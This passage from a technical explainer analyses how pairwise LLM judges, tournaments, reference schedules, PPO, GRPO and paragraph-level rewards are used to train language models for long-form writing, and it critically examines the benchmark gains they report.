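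This takes seven calls. Because an unlucky pairing can eliminate a good draft early, the program can repeat the tournament $M$ times with new pairings and add up the points. If draft $i$ has $s_i$ points in total, its reward is

$$r_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}},$$

so the draft with the most points earns 1 and the one with the fewest earns 0. A separate reward checks the format. In another version, the judge reads four drafts at once and chooses two. One such tournament takes only three calls, but each call is about twice as long.

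Zhang and colleagues deal with unlucky pairings by seeding the tournament. The policy writes one draft in the group by always choosing the most probable next token. The judge first compares every other draft with this one to get a rough ranking. The knockout rounds then pair the highest-ranked draft with the lowest-ranked, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. The two stages take $2(N-1)$ comparisons in total.

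*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses more judge calls for a smaller group of drafts. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, writes four drafts and then acts as its own judge. It judges each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order, which makes 24 calls. A draft's reward is the number of verdicts it wins, divided by 24. Each draft is involved in only 12 verdicts, so the highest possible reward is 0.5, but GRPO removes this scaling when it normalises the rewards.

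Ou and colleagues describe this as Copeland-style, after a voting method that ranks candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win. Copeland's method would count a 3–1 result between two drafts as one win, whereas SERL counts it as three wins for one draft and one for the other. A narrow victory in SERL therefore counts for less than a clear one.

Two additions guard against a judge's preference for long texts. A verdict counts only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's, and each win is multiplied by

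$$\frac{\text{length of the losing draft}}{\text{length of the winning draft}}.$$

A 1,000-word story earns 1.1 wins for beating an 1,100-word story, while the longer story would earn only 0.91 for beating the shorter one. The policy is also trained as a judge and rewarded for verdicts that agree with the overall ranking. This encourages consistency, but with no outside judge, a consistent mistake earns the same reward as a correct verdict.

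The number of judge calls varies widely between these designs:

| Design | Used by | Calls for $N$ drafts | Calls for 8 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared reference | Lei and colleagues | $N$ | 8 |
| One random draft as reference | Jia and colleagues | $N-1$ per vote | 7 |
| A random opponent for each draft | Wei and colleagues | $N$ | 8 |
| Knockout in pairs, $M$ times | Yang and colleagues | $M(N-1)$ | 21 if $M=3$ |
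| Seeded knockout, both orders | Zhang and colleagues | $4(N-1)$ | 28 |
| All pairs, one order | Yang and colleagues, as a baseline | $N(N-1)/2$ | 28 |
| All pairs, four verdicts each | Ou and colleagues | $2N(N-1)$ | 112 (they use 4 drafts, so 24) |

It is less clear which design trains the best policy. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model with several designs and measured how often its travel plans beat those of a strong commercial model. The model won 16.4% of the time after SFT alone, 27.8% after training with a single draft as the reference, 32.5% with the seeded knockout, and 32.9% with all pairs. With only 250 test tasks, each figure has a margin of error of about five or six points. The seeded knockout is therefore indistinguishable from all pairs, with half the comparisons. The single reference's lower result fits the expected loss of resolution, but the gap between it and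 the other two is within the margin of error. These results may also not carry over to stories, and if each design was trained only once, they are weak evidence even for travel plans.

Yang and colleagues report a clear advantage for tournaments over comparing all pairs of drafts. After one pass through the training data, the model trained with all pairs scored 46.25 out of 100 on a benchmark of research reports, and the model trained with three repeated knockouts scored 52.28. The knockouts also needed fewer judge calls per instruction (21 instead of 28) and less training time (68 hours instead of 89).

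However, this was the best of ten tournament settings, and the average of all ten was 47.1, less than a point above all pairs. The order also changed with further training. After the second pass, the version with three repeats had fallen to 47.81, while the version with four had risen from 46.33 to 55.04. Much of this variation is probably chance, since there is no obvious reason why four repeats should be much worse than three at one stage and much better at another. It is also hard to see why a knockout would rank drafts better than all pairs, since it uses only some of the same comparisons. The evidence that knockouts need fewer judge calls is stronger than the evidence that they improve quality.

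### When verdicts form a circle

All these designs treat the judge's verdicts as if they came from a ranking, but no ranking can fit non-transitive verdicts, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's preferences form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A judge compared three models' answers to the same general instructions, seeing each pair in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% of instructions produced a circle when the models differed clearly in quality, and 8.5% did when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was between 21% and 23% in both cases. Deciding the three comparisons by coin toss would produce a circle 25% of the time, so by this measure GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than guessing.

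These are old models, and a stronger judge may produce fewer circles. But the drafts in a group come from the same policy and answer the same instruction, so they resemble the close cases, where circles were most common.

Position bias explains some of the circles. For GPT-4-Turbo, judging each pair in both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer circles than choosing the order at random. Some circles remained even when every verdict was the same in both orders. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased circles, and allowing ties increased both. Writing-RL's template asks for a short explanation and allows ties, and its judge sees each pair in only one order. Xu and colleagues did not test Qwen-Plus, so their results are a reason to check Writing-RL for circles but don't show that it has them.

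A judge may prefer draft A to B, B to C and C to A, while preferring all three to a fourth draft, D. The effect of this circle depends on which drafts are compared and how the results are turned into rewards.

- **All pairs.** A, B and C each win two comparisons and earn the same reward. Ou and colleagues write that counting wins resolves such cycles, but it only turns them into ties. That is a sensible result, because the verdicts give no reason to favour any of the three.
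- **One random draft as reference.** If A is the reference, C wins and B loses. If B is the reference, A wins and C loses. These differences cancel out over many groups, but each group is used only once, so the circle adds noise.
- **Knockout.** Whichever draft meets D in the first round wins the tournament. If A meets D, then B beats C and A beats B in the final. C ends with no points, the same as D. Repeating the tournament with new pairings evens this out.
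- **Prepared reference.** The program never compares two drafts, so a circle cannot appear in the data. But it can still affect the rewards. If draft A beats the reference text and draft B loses to it, A earns the higher reward even if the judge would prefer B in a direct comparison.

The last case is the training version of a problem Xu and colleagues found in benchmarks that compare every model with the same baseline. They ranked 20 models using each in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in all the rankings. Ranking the models by all pairwise comparisons raised the correlation with human preferences only slightly, from 95.0% to 96.4%. Circular preferences are therefore a source of error, but probably a smaller one than the judge's ordinary mistakes.

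### Choosing instructions with room for improvement

A win-or-lose reward carries the most information when the policy wins about half the time. If the policy wins with probability $p$, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when it wins half its comparisons and about 0.05 when it wins one in twenty. Designs that compare drafts with one another keep the win rate near half because the opponent is always as good as the policy. Developers who use prepared reference texts have to control the difficulty themselves.

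Lei and colleagues begin by choosing suitable instructions. Four models (Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) and the untrained policy each write a text for every instruction in the pool. A critic model then grades all five texts. If $s_\pi$ is the grade of the policy's text and $s_j$ the grade of another model's text, the learning potential of the instruction is

$$p_{\text{learn}} = \max_j \, (s_j - s_\pi).$$

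If the policy's lighthouse story gets a 6 and the best of the other four gets a 9, the learning potential is 3. Lei and colleagues discard instructions on which all the other models did badly, since these are often unclear or too difficult. They keep the 1,500 instructions with the highest learning potential from each of their two datasets.

Choosing instructions by the gap between the best text's score and the policy's differs from choosing those on which the policy scores lowest, since a low score may mean that the task is hard for every model. A large gap shows that a better text is possible, though not necessarily one that a 7-billion-parameter model could write. Some of the largest gaps will also come from grading mistakes, because the gap grows whenever the critic overrates the best text or underrates the policy's.

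To test the selection, Lei and colleagues trained on one of the datasets with reference texts by Qwen-Plus and measured the results on WritingBench. The policy started at 83.71. It reached 85.91 when trained on the whole dataset, 86.29 on the instructions where it had scored lowest, and 86.98 on those with the largest gaps. Most of the improvement came from training, and selecting the instructions with the largest gaps added about one point.

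The one-point difference is less certain than the standard deviations of 0.23 to 0.28 suggest, because they come from repeating the evaluation three times, not the training. Results might vary more between training runs with the same settings, and the erratic results of Yang and colleagues show why that matters. The 0.69-point advantage over choosing the lowest-scoring instructions is even less certain.

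### How strong the reference text should be

Lei and colleagues also varied the source of the reference texts, keeping the same reference for each instruction throughout training:

| Source of the reference texts | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| The policy before training | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| The best available text for each instruction | 82.51 |

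When its drafts were compared with the best available texts, the policy ended up worse than it started. Lei and colleagues attribute this to a lack of wins early in training, which made learning unstable.

It is much less clear that a comparison text can be too weak. Lei and colleagues say that the policy soon beats its own earlier texts so often that the rewards stop being informative. Yet training against those texts produced a score only 0.18 points different from training against Qwen-Plus's texts. Qwen-Plus was also the judge, so self-preference may have made its texts harder to beat. Perhaps 400 steps were too few for the problem to show, or perhaps a policy can keep learning for some time from the comparisons it still loses.

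Lei and colleagues spent $609 on reference texts, including $376 on Claude. A developer who used only the policy's own texts as references would save the full $609, though selecting instructions by learning potential would still require texts from stronger models.

Their own solution is to raise the difficulty separately for each instruction. Before training, the program sorts the five texts for each instruction by the critic's grades and starts with the lowest-graded one, usually the policy's own, as the reference. After each PPO update, it replaces every reference that a draft beat with the text graded next higher, if there is one. If the draft ties or loses, the reference stays the same.

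If the policy's new lighthouse story beats its old one, the judge might compare the next attempt with GPT-4o's story. If the new story loses, the judge compares the next attempt with the old one again. The text to beat therefore improves quickly for easy instructions, while for difficult ones it stays at a level the policy still has a chance of beating.

A single verdict is enough to move to the next reference, and the program never moves back. When Lei and colleagues tested Qwen-Plus, it disagreed with the human majority on a quarter of pairs, so some of these moves will be mistakes. The next reference also may not be harder to beat, because the references are ordered by one model's grades for single texts, while a different model decides which text wins and may not agree with that order.

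Few instructions can reach the end of the list. If the policy writes one draft each time an instruction comes up, the 12,800 drafts of a training run cover each of the roughly 3,000 instructions about four times. A draft is compared with the fifth reference only if the first four drafts all win and the instruction comes up again. If drafts win half the time, the chance of four wins in a row is one in 16. On average, two of the four drafts will win, which leaves the third reference as the current one. The schedule therefore mostly keeps the strongest texts out of training, which may be useful, given what happened when drafts were compared only with the best ones.

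Lei and colleagues measured the effect of the schedule by comparing average scores over three benchmarks. The policy started at 82.17. It reached 83.41 without a schedule, 83.83 with a static schedule that divided the dataset into two parts by difficulty, and 84.49 with the dynamic schedule. The dynamic schedule's lead of 1.08 points over no schedule is large compared with the standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.23, but its lead of 0.66 over the static schedule is not large compared with the static result's standard deviation of 0.54.

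On WritingBench alone, the model trained with the dynamic schedule scored 87.23, only 0.25 points more than the model trained against fixed references written by Qwen-Plus. The two runs used different training data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a fixed reference of moderate difficulty may provide most of the schedule's benefit.

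## How PPO learns from one verdict on a long text

The judge's comparison produces a single number, whatever text the draft is compared with. A lighthouse story of 5,000 tokens is the product of 5,000 successive choices, and the training program receives the win, tie or loss only after the last one. PPO must use that one number to raise or lower the probability of each token. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe this as the credit assignment problem. It is hard to tell which actions mattered because rewards come long after the actions that earned them.

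A verdict with three possible values carries at most 1.6 bits of information, far too little to separate the good choices in a story from the bad ones. The policy can learn only by averaging over many drafts. If stories that end with a character waking from a dream lose more often, training makes such endings rarer, even though each reward is for the whole story.

### From one reward to an advantage for every token

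SFT raises the log-probability of every token in an example text. PPO belongs to a family of policy gradient methods, which do something similar with the policy's own drafts. They multiply each token's term by its advantage $\hat{A}_t$, and in the simplest version they change the parameters to increase

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{A}_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If every advantage were 1, this would be SFT on a text the policy wrote.

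To calculate the advantages, PPO needs a prediction of each draft's final reward. The value model reads the instruction and the draft up to token $t$ and outputs this prediction, $V_t$. Training adjusts the value model's parameters to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards the drafts receive.

In standard PPO, the value model reads the same text as the policy, without the reference text. This makes its task harder in Writing-RL, where a win leads to a new, usually stronger reference. The same story may then be less likely to win, even though the value model's input hasn't changed.

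Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) combines the predictions with the reward. It starts from the change in expectation at each token,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward given at that token. Without a KL penalty, $r_t$ is zero everywhere except at the last token, where it equals the verdict's reward, $R$. The advantage is a weighted sum of this change and all later ones:

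$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of distant rewards, and $\lambda$ determines how much the estimate relies on the actual outcome instead of the value model's next predictions. Lei and colleagues set both to 1. All the intermediate predictions then cancel:

$$\hat{A}_t = (V_{t+1} - V_t) + (V_{t+2} - V_{t+1}) + \dots + (R - V_T) = R - V_t.$$

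Apart from any KL term, a token's advantage is simply the final reward minus the prediction at that point. Suppose that the value model gives the lighthouse story a 0.4 at the opening, 0.5 in the middle and 0.7 just before the ending. The advantages at those points depend on the verdict:

| Point in the story | Prediction | Advantage after a win | After a tie | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
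| Opening | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Before the ending | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

After a win, the opening gets the largest advantage, regardless of its quality, because the predicted chance of winning was lowest there. As long as the predictions lie between 0 and 1, every token in a winning draft has a positive advantage, even in a clumsy paragraph, and every token in a losing draft has a negative one, even in its best sentence.

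Setting $\lambda$ to 0 would give more local credit. If the three points were consecutive steps, their advantages after a win would be the changes in expectation, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a passage that lowered the prediction would get a negative advantage even in a winning story. But this works only if the value model's predictions are right. Schulman and colleagues show that with $\lambda = 1$, errors in the value model don't bias the policy's updates, though the updates are noisier. Lower values of $\lambda$ reduce the noise but allow those errors to bias the updates.

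The length of the drafts is another reason to choose 1. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward would have less than 1% of its weight 100 tokens before the end, so the training signal for nearly all of a 5,000-token story would depend on the value model's predictions. Even a mild discount of $\gamma = 0.999$ would reduce the reward's weight at the story's opening to below 1%.

### Limiting each update

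Writing long drafts is slow, so it would be wasteful to use each batch for only one small change to the policy. Taking several steps on the same batch with the simple objective often changes the policy far too much, according to Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO therefore keeps track of how far each token's probability has moved since the policy wrote the draft:

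$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the draft, so the ratio starts at 1. PPO then maximises the average over all tokens of

$$\min\Big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\Big),$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest limit. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, and that the word "storm" in the opening had a probability of 0.10 and now has an advantage of 0.6:

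| New probability of "storm" | Ratio | Without clipping | With clipping | PPO uses the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Raising the token's probability increases the objective until the probability reaches 0.12. Above that the objective is flat, so this token contributes no gradient to raise it further. If changes elsewhere have lowered the probability to 0.05, the unclipped value applies and the gradient still raises it. For a token with a negative advantage, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 0.08.

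Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring results on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was −0.39 without any limit and 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Ranges of 0.1 and 0.3 gave 0.76 and 0.70. This is good evidence that repeated updates need a limit, but the networks were tiny, so the results don't show which range suits a language model. Lei and colleagues don't report the clip range or the number of updates per batch. With a single update per batch, the ratio would be 1 when the program calculates the update, so clipping would have no effect.

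Clipping also doesn't limit the total change over a training run, because each new batch starts again with a ratio of 1. If a token's probability rose by 20% with every batch, it would go from 0.10 to more than 0.5 in nine batches.

### The KL penalty over a long draft

The KL penalty compares the policy with the model that training started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, instead of with the policy of a moment ago. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives the form most common with PPO. It subtracts a cost from the reward at every token:

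$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Lei and colleagues use a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.001, which they call modest. Its weight depends on the length of the draft. Suppose that the logarithm averages 0.05, which means that the policy typically gives the tokens it writes about 5% more probability than the starting model would. Over a 5,000-token draft, the penalty comes to

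$$0.001 \times 5{,}000 \times 0.05 = 0.25,$$

or a quarter of the reward for a win. For a 10,000-token draft with the same drift, it would be half. A policy that raised its win rate from 50% to 60% would gain 0.1 in average reward, and an average drift of only 0.02 per token would cancel that gain at 5,000 tokens. The coefficient is therefore less modest for long texts than it looks. It also makes longer drafts more expensive once the policy has drifted.

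This calculation assumes that the penalty enters the reward. A token's advantage then includes the penalty for all later drift that the value model didn't predict. GRPO usually puts the penalty directly into the training loss. In that case, the advantages in the lighthouse example stay at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and each token has its own penalty, which averages 0.00005. These small penalties add up over the draft, so putting them in the loss doesn't make the penalty thousands of times weaker, but it does change which tokens are penalized. If an unusual opening leads the policy into an unusual style for the rest of the story, a penalty in the reward can discourage the opening, while a penalty in the loss acts only on the later tokens.

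Lei and colleagues do not specify which form they use, so the effect of their coefficient is uncertain. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of their GRPO runs because it did not improve the results. The penalty may matter more in longer training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes runs of thousands of steps and warns that the policy can move far from its starting point, whereas Writing-RL stops after about 400 steps.

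### Settings and costs in Writing-RL

Lei and colleagues explain only some of their choices. They use a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises to its full value, to stabilise training. They use the sampling temperature to encourage exploration. The other reasons below are inferences from how PPO works.

| Setting | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B after SFT on writing | Some drafts can win from the start |
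| Value model at the start | Same parameters as the policy | It can already process long texts |
| Policy's learning rate | 0.000001, with warm-up over the first 40% of steps | Noisy verdicts change the policy only slowly |
| Value model's learning rate | 0.00001, with warm-up over the first 5% | Predictions improve before the policy changes much |
| Batch | 32 instructions | Each update averages over several verdicts |
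| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | Drafts vary, so the policy can discover better ones |
| Maximum length | 4,096 tokens for the instruction, 10,000 for the draft | Long texts fit into memory |
| Duration | About 400 steps on 8 GPUs, with a test every 50 steps | Researchers can see when improvement stops |

In a 400-step run, the policy's learning rate rises over about the first 160 steps and the value model's over about the first 20. The value model therefore trains at its full learning rate for most of the period when the policy is changing slowly. This helps because a new value model hasn't yet learned to predict verdicts, and poor predictions make the advantages noisier.

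If the policy wins half its comparisons, the win rate in a batch of 32 verdicts has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so one batch gives little indication of whether the policy is improving. The low learning rate compensates by spreading the learning over many batches.

At a temperature of 1.0, the program draws each token with exactly the probability the policy gives it. A lower temperature would favour the most likely tokens and make the drafts more alike. Liu and colleagues used 0.7, so a lower value can also work.

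Most of the spending on judges and other commercial models comes before training. Preparing the data had a one-time cost of $609, of which $376 went to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $164 to GPT-4o, $31 to DeepSeek-R1 and $28 to Qwen-Plus. These items add up to $10 less than the total Lei and colleagues report, so there is an error somewhere. Writing the policy's own reference texts and grading all the texts also took 76 GPU-hours.

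Each 24-hour training run then takes 192 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, computing would cost $384, about seven times the $54 in judge fees. At Qwen-Plus's prices, those fees pay for at most about 10,000 input tokens per verdict, including both texts, so the average draft is probably no longer than about 5,000 tokens.

Researchers who use a commercial judge don't need GPUs to run their own. Liu and colleagues ran their reasoning judges on 32 GPUs and trained the policy on another 32. Their longest runs took about 120 hours, or about 7,680 GPU-hours, 40 times as many as Writing-RL. The judge accounts for only part of the difference, because they also trained for three times as many steps and used larger batches.

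### Replacing the value model with a group of drafts

The value model in PPO is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes up a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, as *DeepSeekMath* points out, because it has to make a prediction at every token but only the last token has a reward. GRPO removes it. The policy writes a group of drafts for the same instruction, and the advantage of draft $i$ is

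$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Every token in the draft has this same advantage.

If four of eight drafts win and the others lose, each winner has an advantage of 1 and each loser has −1. If only one wins, it has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare win a lot of weight, which helps the policy learn from an unusually good draft. But a win the judge awarded by mistake gets the same weight.

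GRPO doesn't need a value model, but it needs several drafts and verdicts per instruction. With groups of eight, a batch of 32 drafts would cover only four instructions, compared with 32 in Writing-RL's PPO runs. The extra drafts take significant time when the texts are long, because the policy generates each one token by token.

The original GRPO objective also divides each draft's contribution by its length. Each token in a losing draft of 8,000 tokens is therefore penalized a quarter as much as each token in a losing draft of 2,000 tokens. This can be a problem in writing, where a bad text may be long because it is padded. Jia and colleagues describe a later variant, DAPO, which averages over all the tokens in the group and so gives each token equal weight.

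In Writing-RL, PPO and GRPO perform about equally well. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 84.49 over three benchmarks with PPO and 84.51 with GRPO. PPO scored higher on WritingBench (87.23 against 86.29) and LongBench-Write (93.06 against 91.84), while GRPO scored higher on Creative-Writing-Bench (75.41 against 73.19). Lei and colleagues conclude that the gains come from their data, rewards and schedule, not from the choice of algorithm. The close averages support this, although one comparison on one model can't rule out differences in other settings. The scores also don't show which algorithm needed less computation.

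Neither GRPO nor PPO identifies which passage made a text lose the comparison. GRPO gives every token in the text the same advantage, and PPO's advantages vary only with the value model's predictions. The judge may have written that the ending was abrupt, but the program keeps only the letter of the verdict.

Adding more rewards for the whole draft doesn't solve this. In LongWriter-Zero, Wu and colleagues calculate separate advantages for length, writing quality and format, then average them so that none dominates. If a draft's advantages are 1, −1 and 1, every token gets an advantage of one-third, so training makes even the badly written sentences more likely.

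### Rewards for single passages

*Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives each paragraph its own reward. The policy writes research reports from an outline. At each step, it reads the question, the title of the next section and the text so far, then writes eight candidates for the next paragraph. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives each candidate three grades from 0 to 5, for how well it follows the outline, fits the preceding text and addresses the question. The reward is the average of the three grades, and GRPO compares the rewards of the eight candidates. Since the candidates all continue the same text, any difference in reward comes from the paragraph or from errors in grading.

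The team compared this with GRPO training in which each document gets one overall score. They also tried a version that gives each paragraph one overall score instead of three. These are the results on DeepResearch Bench, a test of long research reports scored out of 100:

| Model | Before this training | One score per document | One score per paragraph | Three scores per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
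| Qwen3-8B | 29.49 | 33.42 | 34.55 | 35.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.85 | 36.03 | 36.48 | 38.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.09 | 27.60 | 29.55 | 31.16 |

The full method beat document-level training by 2.2 to 3.6 points, but it changed both the size of the passage being scored and the number of criteria. Moving from one score per document to one per paragraph accounts for 0.5 to 2 points. For Qwen3-32B, most of the gain came from the more detailed criteria.

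Xu and colleagues also tested how much of the gain comes from grading each paragraph and how much from giving each paragraph its own advantage. They graded each paragraph but added the grades together, so that all paragraphs in a document shared one advantage. Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 34.16, about a third of the way from document-level training to the full method. On WritingBench, the score rose from 63.7 to 68.8, about three-quarters of the full method's gain, and separate advantages raised it to 70.6. Separate advantages seem to help, but part of the benefit comes from having the judge grade shorter passages.

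Gemini 2.5 Flash provided both the training rewards and the final scores, which could favour a policy trained on its detailed criteria. However, a Qwen model ranked the methods in the same order. Human annotators also preferred the full method. When they ranked three texts, its average rank was 1.84, compared with 2.41 for document-level training and 2.72 for the original model.

Paragraph-level training was also more stable. Document-level training collapsed at around step 80 without a KL penalty. With the penalty, it levelled off at a reward of about 3.3, compared with 4.3 for paragraph-level training. Each paragraph-level step took longer (52.8 seconds instead of 45.2), but the policy reached the target score in 300 steps, or 4.4 hours. Document-level training was still unstable after 450 steps, or 5.6 hours.

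Passages can be too long or too short. With Qwen3-8B, the score rose from 34.26 with two passages to 36.95 with six, then fell to 33.20 with eight. Xu and colleagues suggest that very short passages harm the coherence of the whole document.

The method also ignores a paragraph's effect on later ones. If the lighthouse story mentions a cracked lamp in its first scene and the lamp fails in the storm at the end, the first scene gets no credit for preparing the ending. Xu and colleagues describe the rewards of other paragraphs as interference, but the rewards of later paragraphs partly reflect how well the earlier one set them up.

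*DeepSeekMath* describes a compromise for mathematics. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps. If three scenes of a story had normalised rewards of 0.5, −1 and 1, their tokens would have advantages of 0.5, 0 and 1. The weak middle scene would get some credit for the strong ending, whether or not it contributed to that ending. Under the method of Xu and colleagues, the middle scene's advantage would be −1.

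*OUTLINEFORGE* (2026) uses planning to address the same problem in scientific writing. It adds higher-level decisions and intermediate states between the instruction and the finished article, which brings choices closer to their consequences.

A pairwise judge could also compare passages, such as two candidates for the next scene after the same opening. The policy would then learn which scene was better. But if each candidate is compared with a reference, a six-scene story with eight candidates per scene would need 48 comparisons, while eight complete drafts would need eight. The judge would also have to evaluate each scene without the story's ending.

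## What the trained models gain

Training with a pairwise judge adds two to three points out of 100 to the average benchmark score of models that have already had SFT on writing. Models without such SFT have gained more. Language models gave nearly all of these scores. The few comparisons by human readers also favour the trained models, but in the most detailed one the readers saw no difference between most of the texts.

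### Writing-RL before and after training

Lei and colleagues trained three models that had already been through SFT on WritingBench's training data. Each cell gives the score of the SFT model, then the score after reinforcement learning with PPO:

| Model | WritingBench | Creative-Writing-Bench | LongBench-Write | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.71 → 87.23 | 70.24 → 73.19 | 92.56 → 93.06 | 82.17 → 84.49 | 2.32 |
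| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.95 → 88.27 | 79.27 → 83.17 | 93.75 → 94.17 | 85.99 → 88.53 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.75 → 87.11 | 77.70 → 82.67 | 90.67 → 92.09 | 84.04 → 87.29 | 3.25 |

Training raised WritingBench scores by about 3.4 points for every model and Creative-Writing-Bench scores by 3 to 5 points. LongBench-Write scores barely changed for the two Qwen models and rose by 1.4 points for Llama, which started lowest. All three models scored above 90 on LongBench-Write before training, so their scores had little room to rise.

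Three models made similar gains, so a lucky training run is unlikely to explain them. But the runs used the same instructions, reward judge and evaluation judges, so a bias in any of these would affect all three.

Reinforcement learning accounts for a small part of the total improvement. Before any training on writing, the three models averaged 69.88, 72.92 and 65.39. SFT then added 12 to 19 points, and reinforcement learning added the last 2 to 3, or roughly 15% of the total. Points may be harder to gain near the top of the scale, so this doesn't mean SFT is the better method. But a developer starting with an ordinary chat model would probably get most of the benefit from SFT.

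As a control, further SFT on reference texts from the reinforcement learning data did not produce the same gain. The Qwen model's average fell from 82.17 to 82.00, and the Llama model's rose from 84.04 to 84.07. Both improved slightly on WritingBench but lost a point or more on Creative-Writing-Bench. Access to new instructions and better texts therefore can't explain the gain from reinforcement learning. However, the control doesn't match the amount of training, since the policy wrote and learned from about 12,800 drafts during reinforcement learning and the control used only a few thousand texts.

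The 7-billion-parameter policy scored higher on average than Qwen-Plus, the model that judged its drafts (84.49 against 83.27), but its lead comes entirely from WritingBench, where Qwen-Plus scored 77.62 and even the SFT model scored 83.71. The policy's SFT examples and half of its reinforcement learning instructions came from the WritingBench project, so it had been trained on similar tasks. Qwen-Plus scored higher on Creative-Writing-Bench (76.78 against 73.19) and LongBench-Write (95.42 against 93.06), so the policy's higher average doesn't make it the better writer. The evidence for the 14-billion-parameter model is stronger, since it beat GPT-4o on all three benchmarks and Qwen-Plus on two.

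Lei and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a poem on desolation and hope, written for a student's recitation competition. The trained model describes salt crystals growing into white fields and abandoned oil tanks turning into whale vertebrae. The comparison poem describes a single blade of grass in a wasteland, and its last stanza repeats one line four times. The trained model's poem is clearly more original. But the comparison poem comes from the instruction-tuned model before any training on writing, so supervised fine-tuning may explain much of the difference. The example is also a short poem, which makes it weak evidence of improvement on long texts.

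### Results from other systems

Other groups have reported larger gains, mostly with models that had not been through SFT on writing:

| System | Policy | Reward judge | Benchmark | Before → after | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-Zero | Qwen3-32B-Base | Generative reward model trained for writing | WritingBench (out of 10) | 6.89 → 8.29 | None reported |
| Writing-R1 | In-house model after SFT | Same as Writing-Zero | WritingBench (out of 10) | 8.56 → 8.68 | 166 test cases |
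| UniCreative | Qwen3-8B in thinking mode | Generative reward model trained on stories and greetings | WritingBench (out of 100) | 77.11 → 82.42 | None in the main results |
| Tournament-GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with web search | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | DeepResearch Bench (out of 100) | 32.13 → 55.09 | None reported |

A low starting point explains part of these gains. Writing-Zero began as a base model, so some of its 1.4-point gain must come from learning to answer requests at all. It still scored below the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model (8.64) and the in-house SFT model (8.56).

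Jia and colleagues got the opposite order on their own test of 211 user requests: Writing-Zero scored 3.84, the instruction-tuned model 3.32 and the SFT model 3.31. The scores come from a reward model that the team trained on human preferences between answers to the same requests, and that they say agrees closely with human judgments. Whether reinforcement learning can replace SFT for writing therefore depends on which test one trusts.

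Writing-R1 is more comparable to Writing-RL because it also started from a model already trained with SFT. It gained only 0.12 points on WritingBench (1.2 on a 100-point scale), but its score on the team's own test rose from 3.31 to 3.93.

UniCreative (Wei et al., April 2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the smaller models gained more. Scores on WritingBench rose by 10.6 points for the smallest model, 6.0 for the middle one and 5.3 for the largest. The smaller models started with lower scores and had more room to improve. After training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 73.65, slightly above the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's 71.35.

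These gains do not come from pairwise comparison alone, because UniCreative also applies penalties for structure and length. Omitting the outline before a long text lowers the reward by 5 points, more than the 4-point difference between a win and a loss, so planning may account for much of the improvement. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the results table lists two scores for the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, 77.11 and 75.56. The gain would be 6.9 points over the lower score.

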